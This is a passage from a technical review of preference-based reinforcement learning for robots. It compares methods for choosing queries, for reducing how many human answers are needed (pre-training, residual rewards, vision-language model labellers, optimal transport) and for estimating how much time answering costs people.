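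When the simulated teacher could declare ties, the disagreement and entropy methods produced more ties than the other methods but still led to higher returns. Lee and colleagues suggest that pairs the reward model is uncertain about give it a lot of information even when the answer is "equal", although people may find such pairs hard to judge.

The advantage on Quadruped doesn't extend to every task. In the PEBBLE experiments, Lee and colleagues found no extra benefit from disagreement or entropy on the walker or a two-legged runner, and little difference on closing a drawer or opening a window. Both methods generally did better on the harder manipulation tasks. Hejna and Sadigh likewise found that disagreement helped on only some tasks. Disagreement is probably a reasonable default for a difficult task, but these results don't justify claiming a fixed saving in queries.

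In offline learning, *OPRIDE* (2026) criticises choosing queries by how much reward models disagree as an inefficient way to find the best policy. The models can disagree about behaviour that no good policy would produce, and settling that disagreement won't improve the robot. This weakness doesn't always outweigh the benefit, since disagreement was the best of the five methods that Shin and colleagues tested on the medium-sized maze.

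#### When to ask

The timing of the queries matters less than one might expect. Lee and colleagues compared three schedules with the same total number of queries. One had the same number in every session, another had more at the beginning, and the third had more towards the end. If the first schedule started with 100 queries, the second would start with 200 and the third with 50.

Neither uneven schedule gave a large improvement on most tasks. Moderate changes in the schedule seem to make little difference as long as queries continue while the robot learns. Christiano and colleagues had found that making all the queries at the start worked poorly. Neither schedule adjusted to the robot's behavior, and Lee and colleagues suggest testing schedules that adapt during training.

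### Useful answers about the wrong behaviour

Choosing queries by uncertainty may often fail to beat random selection because both methods select queries about behaviour that the robot has already abandoned. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this in a two-dimensional task. A point starts near one corner of a square and has to reach the opposite corner as quickly as possible. The true reward at each step is minus the distance to the goal. The teacher answers eight queries, each comparing two clips of five steps.

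Suppose the point already moves roughly along the diagonal but still wobbles near the middle. Its old experience includes trips into the other corners, where the reward models disagree because few answers have covered those areas. A correct answer to a query about two of those trips may improve the reward model overall, but it hardly affects the point's next attempt because the point no longer goes there. Comparing two recent wobbles would help it straighten its path.

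In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, clips chosen at random or by disagreement typically lay outside the area that the current policy visited. Restricting the queries to recent behaviour made the policy learn much faster. The learned reward matched the true reward less closely in some respects, but it penalised detours more strictly, which gave the policy clearer guidance.

PEBBLE's queries include outdated clips partly because it draws them from the old experience it stores for SAC. Reusing that experience is also PEBBLE's main strength. Algorithms that learn only from fresh experience draw their queries from fresh experience too.

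#### Asking about recent behaviour

The remedy, query-policy alignment (QPA), makes three changes to PEBBLE.

- It draws queries at random from the robot's most recent episodes. On most tasks it uses the last 10, compared with 100 in the PEBBLE setup used for comparison. If PEBBLE picks two clips at random from 100 episodes, the chance that both come from the latest 10 is about 1%.
- It takes half of SAC's training examples from the recent episodes and half from the full store, so that the critic also learns more about the behaviour the teacher has just judged.
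- It crops each answered pair 20 times to create additional training examples, using the idea from SURF.

QPA doesn't measure disagreement between reward models, so it needs only one. To check that recent queries were useful by themselves, Hu and colleagues added only that change to PEBBLE on three locomotion tasks. The selected clips became much more likely under the current policy, and performance improved considerably.

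They also give a mathematical reason to focus on recent behaviour. Let $\epsilon$ be the average error of the learned reward over the states and actions that the current policy visits, and $\alpha$ the critic's average error in estimating the returns that follow from that learned reward. The total error in the critic's estimates, again averaged over what the policy visits, is then at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

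The discount $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count in training. With the usual value of 0.99, an average reward error of 0.01 can add up to an error of 1 in the estimated return. Reward errors in places the policy never visits don't affect the bound. But the bound covers only the estimated value of what the robot does now, and to improve, the robot also has to estimate the value of actions it doesn't yet take.

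#### How much QPA saves

Hu and colleagues compared the methods using an oracle teacher, with five runs per task. The table gives some of their results, with returns for locomotion tasks and success rates for manipulation tasks.

| Task | Queries | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | SAC on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, walking | 60 | 205 | 544 | 672 | 949 |
| Two-legged walker, walking | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
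| Two-legged walker, walking | 150 | 571 | 830 | 862 | 949 |
| Two-legged runner | 60 | 301 | 379 | 529 | 812 |
| Two-legged runner | 140 | 499 | 591 | 648 | 812 |
| Quadruped, walking | 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Unlock a door | 2,000 | 74% | 51% | 80% | 100% |
| Open a drawer | 3,000 | 58% | 47% | 65% | 92% |
| Open a door | 3,000 | 80% | 50% | 84% | 100% |

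The walker results are the best evidence of a saving, because they cover several budgets. QPA did better with 60 queries than PEBBLE did with 150, so PEBBLE would need more than 2.5 times as many queries to match it. The saving was similar on the runner, where QPA with 60 queries slightly outperformed PEBBLE with 140. QPA's lead over SURF on the walker depends much more on the budget, falling from 192 points with 100 queries to 32 with 150.

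The manipulation results are far less convincing. QPA beat PEBBLE by 5 to 7 percentage points, but most of these averages had a standard deviation of about 40 points. With five runs per method, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of roughly 25 points, so these gaps could easily be due to chance. The Quadruped result is also uncertain, because both methods had a standard deviation of about 300.

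Hu and colleagues, using SURF's official code, found that it did worse than PEBBLE on all three manipulation tasks, although Park and colleagues had found it better on all six of theirs. Variation between runs and the different budgets could each explain some of the reversal. Whatever the cause, SURF's 400-query result for opening a window isn't a good guide to how many queries it would save on another task.

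### Keeping queries recent without making them too narrow

QPA only asks the teacher about behaviour the robot has produced recently. If an arm pulls a drawer open once by accident and not again for ten episodes, QPA will have dropped that clip from the candidates. A teacher who hasn't judged the clip by then can't use it to tell the robot that opening the drawer was right.

Hu and colleagues tested a mixture, drawing 20% or 50% of the queries from the full store of experience, and performance fell. They argue that old experience contains good behaviour only by chance, so searching it wastes queries. That is plausible for the locomotion tasks they tested, where a robot can improve its gait gradually, but it may be less true of manipulation, where one rare event can matter more than the rest of an episode.

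QPA therefore relies on SAC to discover new behaviour. When Hu and colleagues removed the part of SAC that encourages random actions, QPA performed worse. They also warn that if clips are selected from too few episodes, they may be so similar that comparing them does little to improve the reward model.

*Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* criticises methods that concentrate on choosing better queries. The judged clips cover only a limited range of behaviour, and the reward model can fail outside that range. The clips therefore need to include some of what the policy might do next as well as what it does now.

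*PB$^2$* (2025) trains several policies at once to widen the range of candidate clips. One policy, the anchor, maximises the learned reward, while the others provide variety. The algorithm draws its clips from recent episodes of all the policies, so the clips are recent but show more than one way of doing the task. Training several policies takes more computing and practice, which is easy to provide in simulation but could take a lot of time on a physical robot.

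*Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Heo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces PoLiCER, which judges a clip's relevance by estimating how likely the current policy is to behave as the robot did in the clip. This is a more direct test than the clip's age. An old clip can still qualify if the robot would act the same way today, and a recent one can drop out if the policy has changed quickly. The method should help most when the policy improves in sudden jumps, because a fixed window of ten episodes would then contain both old and new behaviour.

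Heo and colleagues found that relevant queries alone weren't enough. Guidance that is too local can make the reward model overfit to the earliest answers, and the critic then overestimates how good some actions are. PoLiCER monitors the critic's outputs to decide when to reset a reward model and the critic attached to it. A reset takes computing time but no new queries, because the answers don't have to be collected again. PoLiCER consistently outperformed existing methods across a range of locomotion and manipulation tasks.

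## How far can other data and other models replace human answers?

The methods described so far start each task with an untrained reward model, so many of the early answers teach it basic facts, such as that waving the arm about is useless. Often that knowledge already exists, for example in rewards for earlier tasks, a rough formula or a model trained on internet images. Several methods use it so that people only have to supply the rest.

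### A reward model that has seen ten other tasks

Few-shot preference learning, the method of Hejna and Sadigh, trains the reward model on comparisons from ten Meta-World tasks before the robot starts a new one. The tasks are similar, since most require the gripper to reach an object and then move it. But one reward model can't fit all ten, because a clip that is good for closing a window is bad for opening one.

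They therefore use model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which looks for starting weights that a few small updates can turn into a good reward model for any one of the tasks:

$$\psi^* = \arg\min_\psi \sum_i L\big(\psi - \alpha \nabla L(\psi, D_i),\; D_i\big)$$

Here $\psi$ stands for the starting weights, $D_i$ for the comparisons from task $i$, $L$ for the cross-entropy loss and $\alpha$ for the size of an update. Pre-training repeats three steps.

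1. Copy the starting weights and update the copy on 32 comparisons from one task.
2. Measure the loss of the updated copy on 32 comparisons from the same task.
3. Do this for four tasks, then change the starting weights in the direction that would have made the four losses smaller.

On the new task, the algorithm makes 8 to 20 queries every 5,000 steps. After each session it discards the adapted reward model and adapts the pre-trained weights again to all the answers so far, stopping when the model agrees with 95% of them. The reset matters because MAML prepared the pre-trained weights to adapt in a small number of updates, and weights already adapted to clips of the robot's early, clumsy movements are a worse starting point. A version that used the same pre-trained weights but never reset them generally did better than PEBBLE and worse than the full method.

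The robot reached a success rate of nearly 100% on almost all of the six new tasks with a twentieth of the labels in PEBBLE's largest budgets. Including its 1.5 million pre-training labels, the method used about 15 times as many as PEBBLE. Hejna and Sadigh had a working reward and an expert program for each variation of the ten earlier tasks. They recorded the expert, along with behaviour from other variations, a different task and random movement.

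It is less clear how similar the tasks have to be. In a separate test, a simulated runner with a pre-trained reward learned to run at 1.5 metres per second after about 100 queries, while PEBBLE did much worse even with 1,000. But the pre-training had covered ten other speeds, including 1.25 and 1.75, so the new speed fell between two it had already covered. Hejna and Sadigh expect that training from scratch would work better on a task very unlike the earlier ones. Pre-training can also steer a robot away from a crude solution that works. In a trial with a person answering, PEBBLE made some progress at closing a door, probably by slamming the arm into it, whereas the pre-trained reward encouraged the robot to grasp the handle first.

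### Labelling bad behaviour for free

Most laboratories don't have ten solved tasks, but any robot can produce bad behaviour. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024) introduces a method that uses such behaviour, called sub-optimal data pre-training (SDP).

1. The robot acts at random for 50,000 steps.
2. SDP gives every one of those steps the lowest reward the task allows and trains the reward model to predict it.
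3. SAC starts with these steps in its store of experience and practises briefly, so that the first queries show something other than the random behaviour.
4. The usual loop of queries and training begins.

Without the second step, an untrained reward model gives random movement arbitrary scores, and only queries can correct them.

Muslimani and Taylor added SDP to four methods (PEBBLE, SURF, RUNE and MRN) on nine simulated tasks. In 23 of the 36 comparisons, the robot learned significantly faster or performed significantly better at the end with SDP, and in none did it do significantly worse. Chance alone would produce at most about four such improvements. The original methods received the same random recordings without the labels, so extra data can't explain the gain. The other 13 comparisons are inconclusive, because five runs per method are too few to detect a small effect.

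SDP assumes that the recordings are bad. On the drawer task, a gripper resting on the handle of a closed drawer scores 5.6 out of 10, because reaching the handle is a necessary step. If the recordings contained many such moments, SDP would label them all as worthless, and queries would have to correct the reward model. Random movement seldom brings the gripper to the handle. SDP also worked with slightly better data from related tasks. Recordings of a policy that opened a drawer in 14% of attempts helped a robot learn to open a door about as much as recordings of random movement on the door task did.

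SDP replaces only the easy labels, though. It can train the reward model to give flailing a low score, but a person still has to judge which of two competent attempts is better.

### Correcting a rough reward

A hand-written reward can point the robot towards good behaviour even if it is too crude to train on by itself. The method in *Residual Reward Models* keeps such a reward fixed and trains a network on the teacher's answers to correct it:

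$$\hat r(s,a) = r^0(s,a) + r'\big(s,a,r^0(s,a)\big)$$

The rough reward $r^0$ is called the prior, and the correction $r'$ is always between −1 and 1. Suppose the prior for opening a drawer is minus the distance in metres from the gripper to the handle. A gripper touching the handle of a closed drawer gets 0, while a robot that has opened the drawer and moved 20 cm away gets −0.2. The prior therefore ranks the closed drawer higher, but the total reward ranks the two correctly once the network has learned from the answers to add over 0.2 more for an open drawer than for a closed one. Because the prior already brings the gripper to the handle, even the early queries can be about the drawer.

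The tests used three kinds of prior: hand-written distances, code written by GPT-5, and a reward inferred from 50 demonstrations. GPT-5's reward for the two-legged walker is an example of a prior that needs correcting. It adds up points for speed, posture and height, so a robot that stands still at the right height gets half the maximum. The benchmark's own reward multiplies posture by a term for speed, so standing still gets only a sixth of the maximum.

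On two Meta-World tasks, training on the prior alone succeeded in at most 60% of attempts, and adding the learned correction raised this to 100%. The hand-written and GPT-5 priors also made up for missing answers. When the budget fell from 5,000 queries to 500, the versions with these priors kept a success rate of 85% or more, while PEBBLE's dropped below 60%. The version with a prior from demonstrations performed poorly because the demonstrations covered too few situations.

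The robot reached 100% even on a task where the researchers had reversed the sign of the hand-written prior. The correction network receives the prior's value as an input, so it could learn that low values go with preferred behaviour. It could also outweigh the prior, because the distances in these priors are only about 0.01 to 1. A misleading prior on a much larger scale would be harder to overturn, so the method rescales large priors.

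The hand-written priors in this approach need the positions of the object and the goal, which a simulator provides directly, and GPT-5 received the simulator's source code. For camera images, the researchers had to rely on the starting positions alone, and on a real arm they attached a marker to the cube to track it. Such measurements require some of the equipment that preference learning was supposed to make unnecessary. If the equipment is already available, the gain can be large. After 800,000 training steps in simulation, with a program answering the queries, the real arm succeeded at a pick-and-reach task in 95% of attempts with a prior and 0% with PEBBLE.

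### How a model answers a query

Vision-language models can answer the queries instead of people if given a description of the task, such as "open a door". There are two main ways to do this.

An *embedding model* converts an image and a sentence into two lists of numbers, which are similar if the image fits the sentence. To answer a query, a program adds up the similarity over all the frames of each clip and picks the clip with the higher total. This takes less than a hundredth of a second, but the scores are coarse. In *Preference VLM*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025) plotted the scores of an embedding model called LIV during a perfect door-opening and found that they only partly followed the robot's progress. Robots trained only on LIV's answers had no meaningful success on any of five Meta-World tasks.

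A general-purpose model such as GPT-4o can look at two images and explain which is better. An earlier method, RL-VLM-F, showed such a model a single image from each attempt, which hides how the robot got there. *VARP* (Singh, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) draws the gripper's path on the final image, in a colour that darkens from start to finish. GPT-4o first describes how well each image meets the goal. In response to a second prompt, it then chooses one or states no preference. The program discards the pair if GPT-4o states no preference.

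When the two attempts ended in nearly the same position, drawing the path raised the share of the model's answers that agreed with the benchmark's reward from 68% to 84%. That increased the most information each answer could carry from 0.10 bits to 0.37, almost four times as much. But this calculation assumes that mistakes are independent. If the model can't detect whether the gripper has closed on the handle, it may make the same mistake on every similar pair, and asking it more often won't help.

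VARP also adds a term to the reward model's loss that raises the predicted return of the current policy's behaviour. Singh and colleagues intend this to keep the reward in line with what the robot can achieve and to stop the robot from exploiting errors in the reward. As the formula stands, the term favours the robot's current behaviour whether it is good or bad, so the answers have to counteract it when the behaviour is bad. With both changes, success rates on three Meta-World tasks rose from below 50% to around 80%, without any human answers. The method needs a calibrated camera with a clear view of the path, and Singh and colleagues expect it to do less well on very long tasks with many stages.

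GPT-4o dates from 2024 and current models are far more capable, so 84% is probably a low estimate of how well a model could judge these images today. A better model would still lack any information missing from the image, such as how hard the gripper is pressing, or from the task description. For example, "open the drawer" is enough to judge whether the drawer is open, but if the owner wants it opened slowly because there are glasses inside, a person has to specify that.

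### Sending only the doubtful pairs to a teacher

PrefVLM, the method in *Preference VLM*, gets most answers from the embedding model and the rest from a teacher. It finds doubtful answers with the filter from RIME, which keeps, reverses or discards an answer depending on how strongly the reward model's predictions contradict it. PrefVLM can send the teacher the pairs that RIME would discard.

The teacher's answers also improve the embedding model. LIV stays fixed, and two small networks on top of it learn to adjust its output. They train on the teacher's answers and on predicting the robot's action from two consecutive images, which needs no labels. Without this second task, the success rate rose and then fell, because the teacher's answers were about early, clumsy behaviour that the robot no longer showed.

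The filter can't replace the teacher altogether. When Ghosh and colleagues tried it without any answers from a teacher, the robot hardly improved. The reward model had been trained on LIV's mistakes, so it couldn't identify them.

A year later, *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to more tasks under the name ROVED.

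| | PrefVLM (2025) | ROVED (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-World tasks | 5 | 8 |
| Labels in total, mostly from the embedding model | up to 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Share of each new batch that can go to the teacher | 5% | 25% |
| Teacher's answers needed to match PEBBLE | 1,000 instead of 2,000 | 50% fewer on most tasks, 80% fewer for opening a drawer |
| The same after training on a related task | 500 instead of 2,000 | 75% to 90% fewer |

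The comparison with PEBBLE is fairer than many. Ghosh and colleagues first tested PEBBLE with budgets from 1,000 to 30,000 queries to find the smallest that gave a success rate above 50%, instead of taking its largest published budget. They also gave SURF and MRN as many answers as ROVED, and both did worse than ROVED on every task. ROVED's results were poorer when it sent the teacher random pairs instead of doubtful ones.

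In the tests in the last row of the table, the embedding model had already adapted to a closely related task, such as closing a window before opening one. The figures leave out the teacher's answers for that earlier task. If closing the window took PrefVLM its usual 1,000 answers, the two tasks together took 1,500, compared with 4,000 for PEBBLE. The saving is then 63% over both tasks, and 75% on the second task alone. The combined saving would grow if the same adapted model helped with more tasks, but the tests covered only two.

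The teacher in ROVED can also be a large model. On a few tasks, Ghosh and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which took about 5 seconds per query. RL-VLM-F used 20,000 queries per run, which would take about 28 hours one at a time. ROVED did as well or better with 10,000. No person answers queries in this setting, so the savings are in computing time and fees.

### Spreading ten answers over a whole dataset

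In offline learning, the recordings already contain thousands of pairs that nobody has compared. Labelling these pairs with SURF is risky when the reward model has been trained on only a few answers. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which starts from ten answered pairs, SURF's extra labels reduced the score on one Hopper dataset from 37 to 9.

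VOTP gets its extra labels using S3D, a video model trained on a large collection of clips of everyday human activities. S3D converts each clip into a list of numbers, so that clips showing similar motion end up close together. VOTP then matches unanswered clips to answered ones by *optimal transport*, the problem of moving goods from warehouses to shops at the lowest total cost when every warehouse must be emptied and every shop filled. The answered clips are the warehouses, the unanswered clips are the shops, and the distance between two clips takes the place of the shipping cost. Because every answered clip's full share must be used, no single one can account for all the matches.

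Suppose a teacher preferred clip W to clip L, and VOTP has to compare two new clips, X and Y. The best plan sends the following shares:

| | to X | to Y |
|---|---|---|
| from L, the loser | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| from W, the winner | 0.1 | 0.4 |

X mostly resembles the loser and Y the winner. VOTP multiplies the shares that support this reading, subtracts the product of the shares that support the opposite, and adds up the results over all answered pairs:

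$$S(X,Y) = \sum_{(L,W)} \left( \mu_{LX}\,\mu_{WY} - \mu_{LY}\,\mu_{WX} \right)$$

The symbol $\mu_{LX}$ is the share that goes from L to X. In the example, the score is 0.16 − 0.01 = 0.15, which is 60% of the maximum of 0.25. A positive score means that Y is better. VOTP keeps the label only if the score is far enough from zero, and the reward model trains on the ten real answers and the labels VOTP keeps. A stricter threshold gives better labels but fewer of them, so the threshold needs tuning.

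Luu and colleagues used ten answers to label 50,000 pairs for each Meta-World task. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over five runs. The second column gives results for the listwise method of Choi and colleagues, and the fourth gives results when a program labels all the extra pairs from the true reward.

| Task | Ten answers only | Listwise method | VOTP | Program labels every pair | True reward |
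|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door | 36.8 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 90.4 | 79.2 |
| Open a drawer | 36.0 | 70.0 | 71.2 | 80.4 | 83.2 |
| Slide a plate | 15.2 | 38.0 | 57.6 | 62.4 | 56.0 |
| Sweep into a hole | 36.0 | 64.0 | 57.6 | 59.0 | 65.6 |

The extra labels were clearly useful, and on three of the four tasks they worked nearly as well as the program's labels. VOTP's advantage over the listwise method is much less certain, since it was clearly better only at sliding the plate.

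On four D4RL locomotion datasets, VOTP averaged 93 points and training on the true reward averaged 94. These similar scores are weaker evidence for the quality of VOTP's labels than they appear, because Shin and colleagues had found that a constant reward did as well as the true one on some of the Hopper data. A run with no reward would show how much the labels contributed to VOTP's score.

VOTP needs a large set of recordings with video, and it can only pass on distinctions that S3D detects and the ten answers cover. Replacing S3D with models that process single images generally made the results worse, so motion seems to matter. Changes in lighting, texture or background made little difference. The matching slows as the number of answers grows, but that is a minor problem for a method meant for ten answers.

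### Who gave the "human" answers

*Preference VLM* refers to "human feedback" throughout, and its main result is that the robot needs half as many human annotations. But it describes no participants, instructions or labelling procedure. PrefVLM and the comparison methods that used a teacher would have needed about 125,000 answers for five tasks with five runs each. People are very unlikely to have given that many without the paper mentioning them, so a program almost certainly generated the answers from the benchmark's reward.

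The ROVED paper uses the term "oracle" instead of "human" and defines it as either a person or a large model. It doesn't specify which kind answered in the main tests, but the number of queries again suggests a program. In one of the transfer tests, PEBBLE used 25,000 queries per run, so the five runs behind a single learning curve required 125,000 answers.

| Method | Source of the answers in the main simulated tests |
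|---|---|
| Few-shot preference learning | program |
| SDP | program |
| Residual reward models | program |
| VARP | GPT-4o, or a program in the tests of its extra loss term |
| PrefVLM | described as human, almost certainly a program |
| ROVED | not stated, almost certainly a program, or Gemini 1.5 Pro in a separate test |
| VOTP | program, except for people on one Hopper dataset |

Few-shot preference learning, SDP, residual reward models and VOTP also had small trials with people. The papers on PrefVLM, ROVED and VARP report none. The lack of trials matters especially for PrefVLM and ROVED, because they send the teacher the pairs that their own models can't settle. A program acting as the teacher can answer those pairs as easily as any others, but a person may take longer and make more mistakes. In that case, halving the number of answers would save less than half the work.

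## What does an answer cost the person who gives it?

Assuming each answer takes five seconds, the 400 queries that SURF used for opening a window take about 33 minutes, which one person could manage in a single sitting. The 25,000 queries in PEBBLE's smaller budget for opening a drawer take about 35 hours. The actual time per answer depends on how long the clips are, how visibly they differ and what kind of answer the person has to give.

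### From queries to hours

Christiano and colleagues collected 900 comparisons of one- to two-second clips for the backflip in less than an hour, or under four seconds per comparison. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) had people compare videos, up to eight seconds each, of a robot arm moving a can from a table to a bin. With an ordinary side-by-side display, 21 people took an average of 22.5 minutes for 115 pairs, or about 12 seconds per pair. In an earlier trial with only 36 pairs, 12 people took 26 seconds per pair. Practice probably explains part of the difference, because people in the larger study got faster as they went.

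| Time per answer | 400 queries | 25,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 27 minutes | 28 hours |
| 5 seconds | 33 minutes | 35 hours |
| 12 seconds | 80 minutes | 83 hours |
| 26 seconds | 2.9 hours | 181 hours |

When people do answer, researchers usually ask for little of their time. Preference Transformer, a paper on an offline method, reports ten minutes or less of labelling for most of its datasets and one to two hours for those that took longest.

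Online learning adds waiting time, because the robot has to practise between batches of questions. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) had people answer in seven three-minute rounds, each followed by about two minutes of retraining. A session with 21 minutes of answering therefore lasted about 35 minutes.

### Informative questions that people can't answer

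One pair of clips can take much more effort to judge than another, even when the clips are equally long. Hejna and Sadigh found that pairs chosen by ensemble disagreement often look identical to people. The reward models receive exact positions as numbers, so they can disagree strongly about two clips that differ by only a few degrees at one joint. A person may replay both clips several times and still have to guess.

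In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) give the example of a robot learning how fast its user wants it to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. The question that halves the range compares 4.9 with 5.1 metres per second, a difference nobody can see. Bıyık and colleagues therefore choose questions by information gain, the measure used earlier for the hurried and cautious passengers. It subtracts the person's uncertainty about the answer from the robot's, so questions the person finds hard to answer score low.

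The main alternative at the time was *volume removal*, which selects the question whose answer should rule out the most candidate preferences. For two clips, its score is $1 - p_A^2 - p_B^2$, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the robot's predicted probabilities of the two answers. The table applies both measures to the two passengers.

| Clip A compared with clip B | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
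| Faster by 1, further away by 1 | 0.04 | 0 bits |
| Identical | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Faster by 2, closer by 2 | 0.50 | 0.87 bits |

Volume removal gives two identical clips the highest possible score, the same as the best question in the table. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this always happens. The method works in practice only because the search for the highest-scoring question usually gets stuck on a more useful one before it finds an identical pair.

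Fifteen people tried both methods on simulated driving and tossing tasks, and 12 people tried them on a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced them. People rated the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks. On the driving and tossing tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

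These results show that volume removal produces hard questions, but they don't show that information gain produces unusually easy ones. In simulation, information gain led to far fewer wrong answers than volume removal but only slightly fewer than random questions, and the study with people didn't include random questions. Under information gain, a pair also counts as easy if the person would value the two clips very differently, even if the difference isn't visible. For example, a gripper that squeezes a glass too hard may look just like one that holds it gently.

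#### When to stop asking

Bıyık and colleagues also derive a rule for when to stop. They give each question $Q$ a cost $c(Q)$, subtract it from the expected information, and end the session when even the best question has a negative balance:

$$\max_Q \big[\text{information}(Q) - c(Q)\big] < 0$$

If the burden of answering a question is set equal to 0.1 bits of information, the robot stops once no question is expected to provide more than that. It has no reason to continue in the hope of a better question later, because on average each answer can only reduce the information that further questions add.

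The rule needs an exchange rate between bits and human effort, which the mathematics doesn't determine. For their experiments, the researchers set the cost by testing it on 100 simulated users. They also assigned a lower cost to a question if its two clips differed mainly in one feature, because they assumed people would find it easier to interpret.

### Clips that differ visibly

A program can create a clear pair instead of searching old recordings for one. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) does this for rewards that are weighted sums of known features.

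1. The program draws many sets of weights that fit the answers so far and keeps a few that differ greatly from each other.
2. For each set, it plans the behaviour that would be best if those weights were correct.
3. It calculates the information gain for every pair of these behaviours.
4. It repeats the process in different surroundings, for example with gravel in place of grass, and asks about the best pair it finds.

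For the two passengers, this would mean showing the hurried passenger's ideal drive next to the cautious passenger's, on a road where they clearly differ.

In one study, 25 people each answered six queries per task with each of three methods. The tasks were carrying coffee across a cluttered table and delivering food through a street network. Afterwards, participants filled in the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a standard questionnaire covering mental and physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and success. The table gives the median scores.

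| Measure | CRED | Random behaviour, random surroundings | Robot's current best guess, with some exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of choosing, out of 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Correlation with the true reward, table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with the true reward, delivery | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

The random method did about as well as CRED on the delivery task when simulated users answered the queries. When people answered, it did clearly worse than CRED, and they found its clips harder to judge. People answered only six queries, so the two tests aren't fully comparable, but a simulated user could not have revealed that the clips were confusing.

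The study probably made answering easier than it would be in everyday use. Tung and colleagues told people what to prefer, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics, so nobody had to work out their own priorities. They also drew each route as arrows on a picture, which takes less time to look at than two videos.

*SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) selects pairs of clips that are visibly different in Meta-World, where the reward model is a neural network. It draws random pairs, keeps the 30% with the most gripper movement, and from these picks the pairs whose main directions of movement differ most. It also rewards the robot for exploring places that it has seldom visited but that appear often in the clips people preferred.

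Adding the two changes to MRN raised the average success rate on six tasks from 54% to 97%. On the door-locking task, 250 answers were enough to reach a success rate of nearly 100%, while the other methods needed at least 1,000. But a program answered the queries, and in the main tests it made no mistakes, so easier pairs can't have made its answers more accurate. The improvement must have come from more informative clips and better exploration. Ni and colleagues didn't test whether people find the pairs easier to compare.

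The selection rule also has two weaknesses. A robot holding a drawer open barely moves, so the rule may discard clips that show the robot succeeding. And the program calculates direction as the axis along which the gripper's positions are most spread out, which doesn't show which way the gripper moved along it, so the formula as published can't reliably distinguish pushing from pulling along the same line.

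### Information per second

To save time, a program can choose the question with the most expected information per second instead of per query. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) do this in *Beyond Labels*, where a program learns to tell positive words from negative ones. They timed people answering three types of question, then ran the learning with simulated annotators based on human data. The last column below shows people's response times multiplied by the number of questions.

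| Question | Time | Most information possible | Questions needed for 75% accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this word positive or negative? | 4.4 s | 1 bit | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick the most positive (or negative) of four words and label it | 6.5 s | 3 bits | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 17.3 s | 6.9 bits | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needs the fewest questions, which is the usual measure of efficiency, and fewer than half as many as picking one word, but picking one word takes slightly less total time. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues cut total time by more than 57%, compared with using labels alone, by having the program choose the type of question based on its information rate.

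These savings may not carry over to robots. When people picked a word from a list, each extra word added only 0.63 seconds, because they could read it at a glance. A robot clip has to play, so each extra clip adds at least a second or two unless the clips run side by side, and then the person has to watch several at once. The method should carry over, but someone would first have to time people answering different kinds of question about robot clips.

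### Slower answers with fewer contradictions

A better display can also change how useful an answer is. In the first trial by Lyu and colleagues, people missed details such as a slight collision between the can and the table, weren't sure which criteria to use, and got bored. One called the task "incredibly tedious". The researchers then built an interface, FARPLS, with buttons that jump to important moments such as collisions and the release of the can. It also shows how each clip differs from the average, starts with pairs that are easy to tell apart, and gives feedback on consistency.

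They compared it with the plain display in a study of 42 people, 21 for each interface. Ten of the 115 pairs were repeats, to check whether people gave the same answer twice.

| Measure | Plain display | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Time per pair | 12 s | 16 s |
| Same answer on repeated pairs | 79% | 89% |
| Mental load, out of 7 | 3.28 | 3.00 |
| Boredom, out of 7 | 4.95 | 4.19 |

The difference in mental load wasn't statistically significant, and mental load was measured with a single question instead of a full questionnaire like NASA-TLX. The other differences were significant.

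By a rough calculation, FARPLS and the plain display yield practically the same amount of information per minute, despite the extra time FARPLS takes. If errors are independent and equally likely on every pair, and nobody declares a tie, two answers agree when both are right or both are wrong. The 79% agreement with the plain display then implies that about 12% of answers are wrong, and the 89% agreement with FARPLS implies about 6%. An answer therefore carries at most 0.47 bits with the plain display and 0.68 with FARPLS. Dividing these limits by the time per pair gives 2.4 and 2.5 bits per minute, respectively.

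The slower interface could still be the better choice, because wrong answers can harm training more than the information calculation suggests. PEBBLE needed about four times as many answers on Quadruped when 10% were wrong, although the calculation predicted less than twice as many. However, people can be consistent without being accurate, for example if they overlook the same collision twice.

### Rating one clip at a time

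A person who rates single clips has half as much to watch per answer. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, introduce a method called R4 that learns from ratings such as bad, neutral and good. It takes one clip from each rating class, ranks the clips by predicted return, and penalises the difference between rank and rating:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\text{rank}_i - \text{rating}_i\right)^2$$

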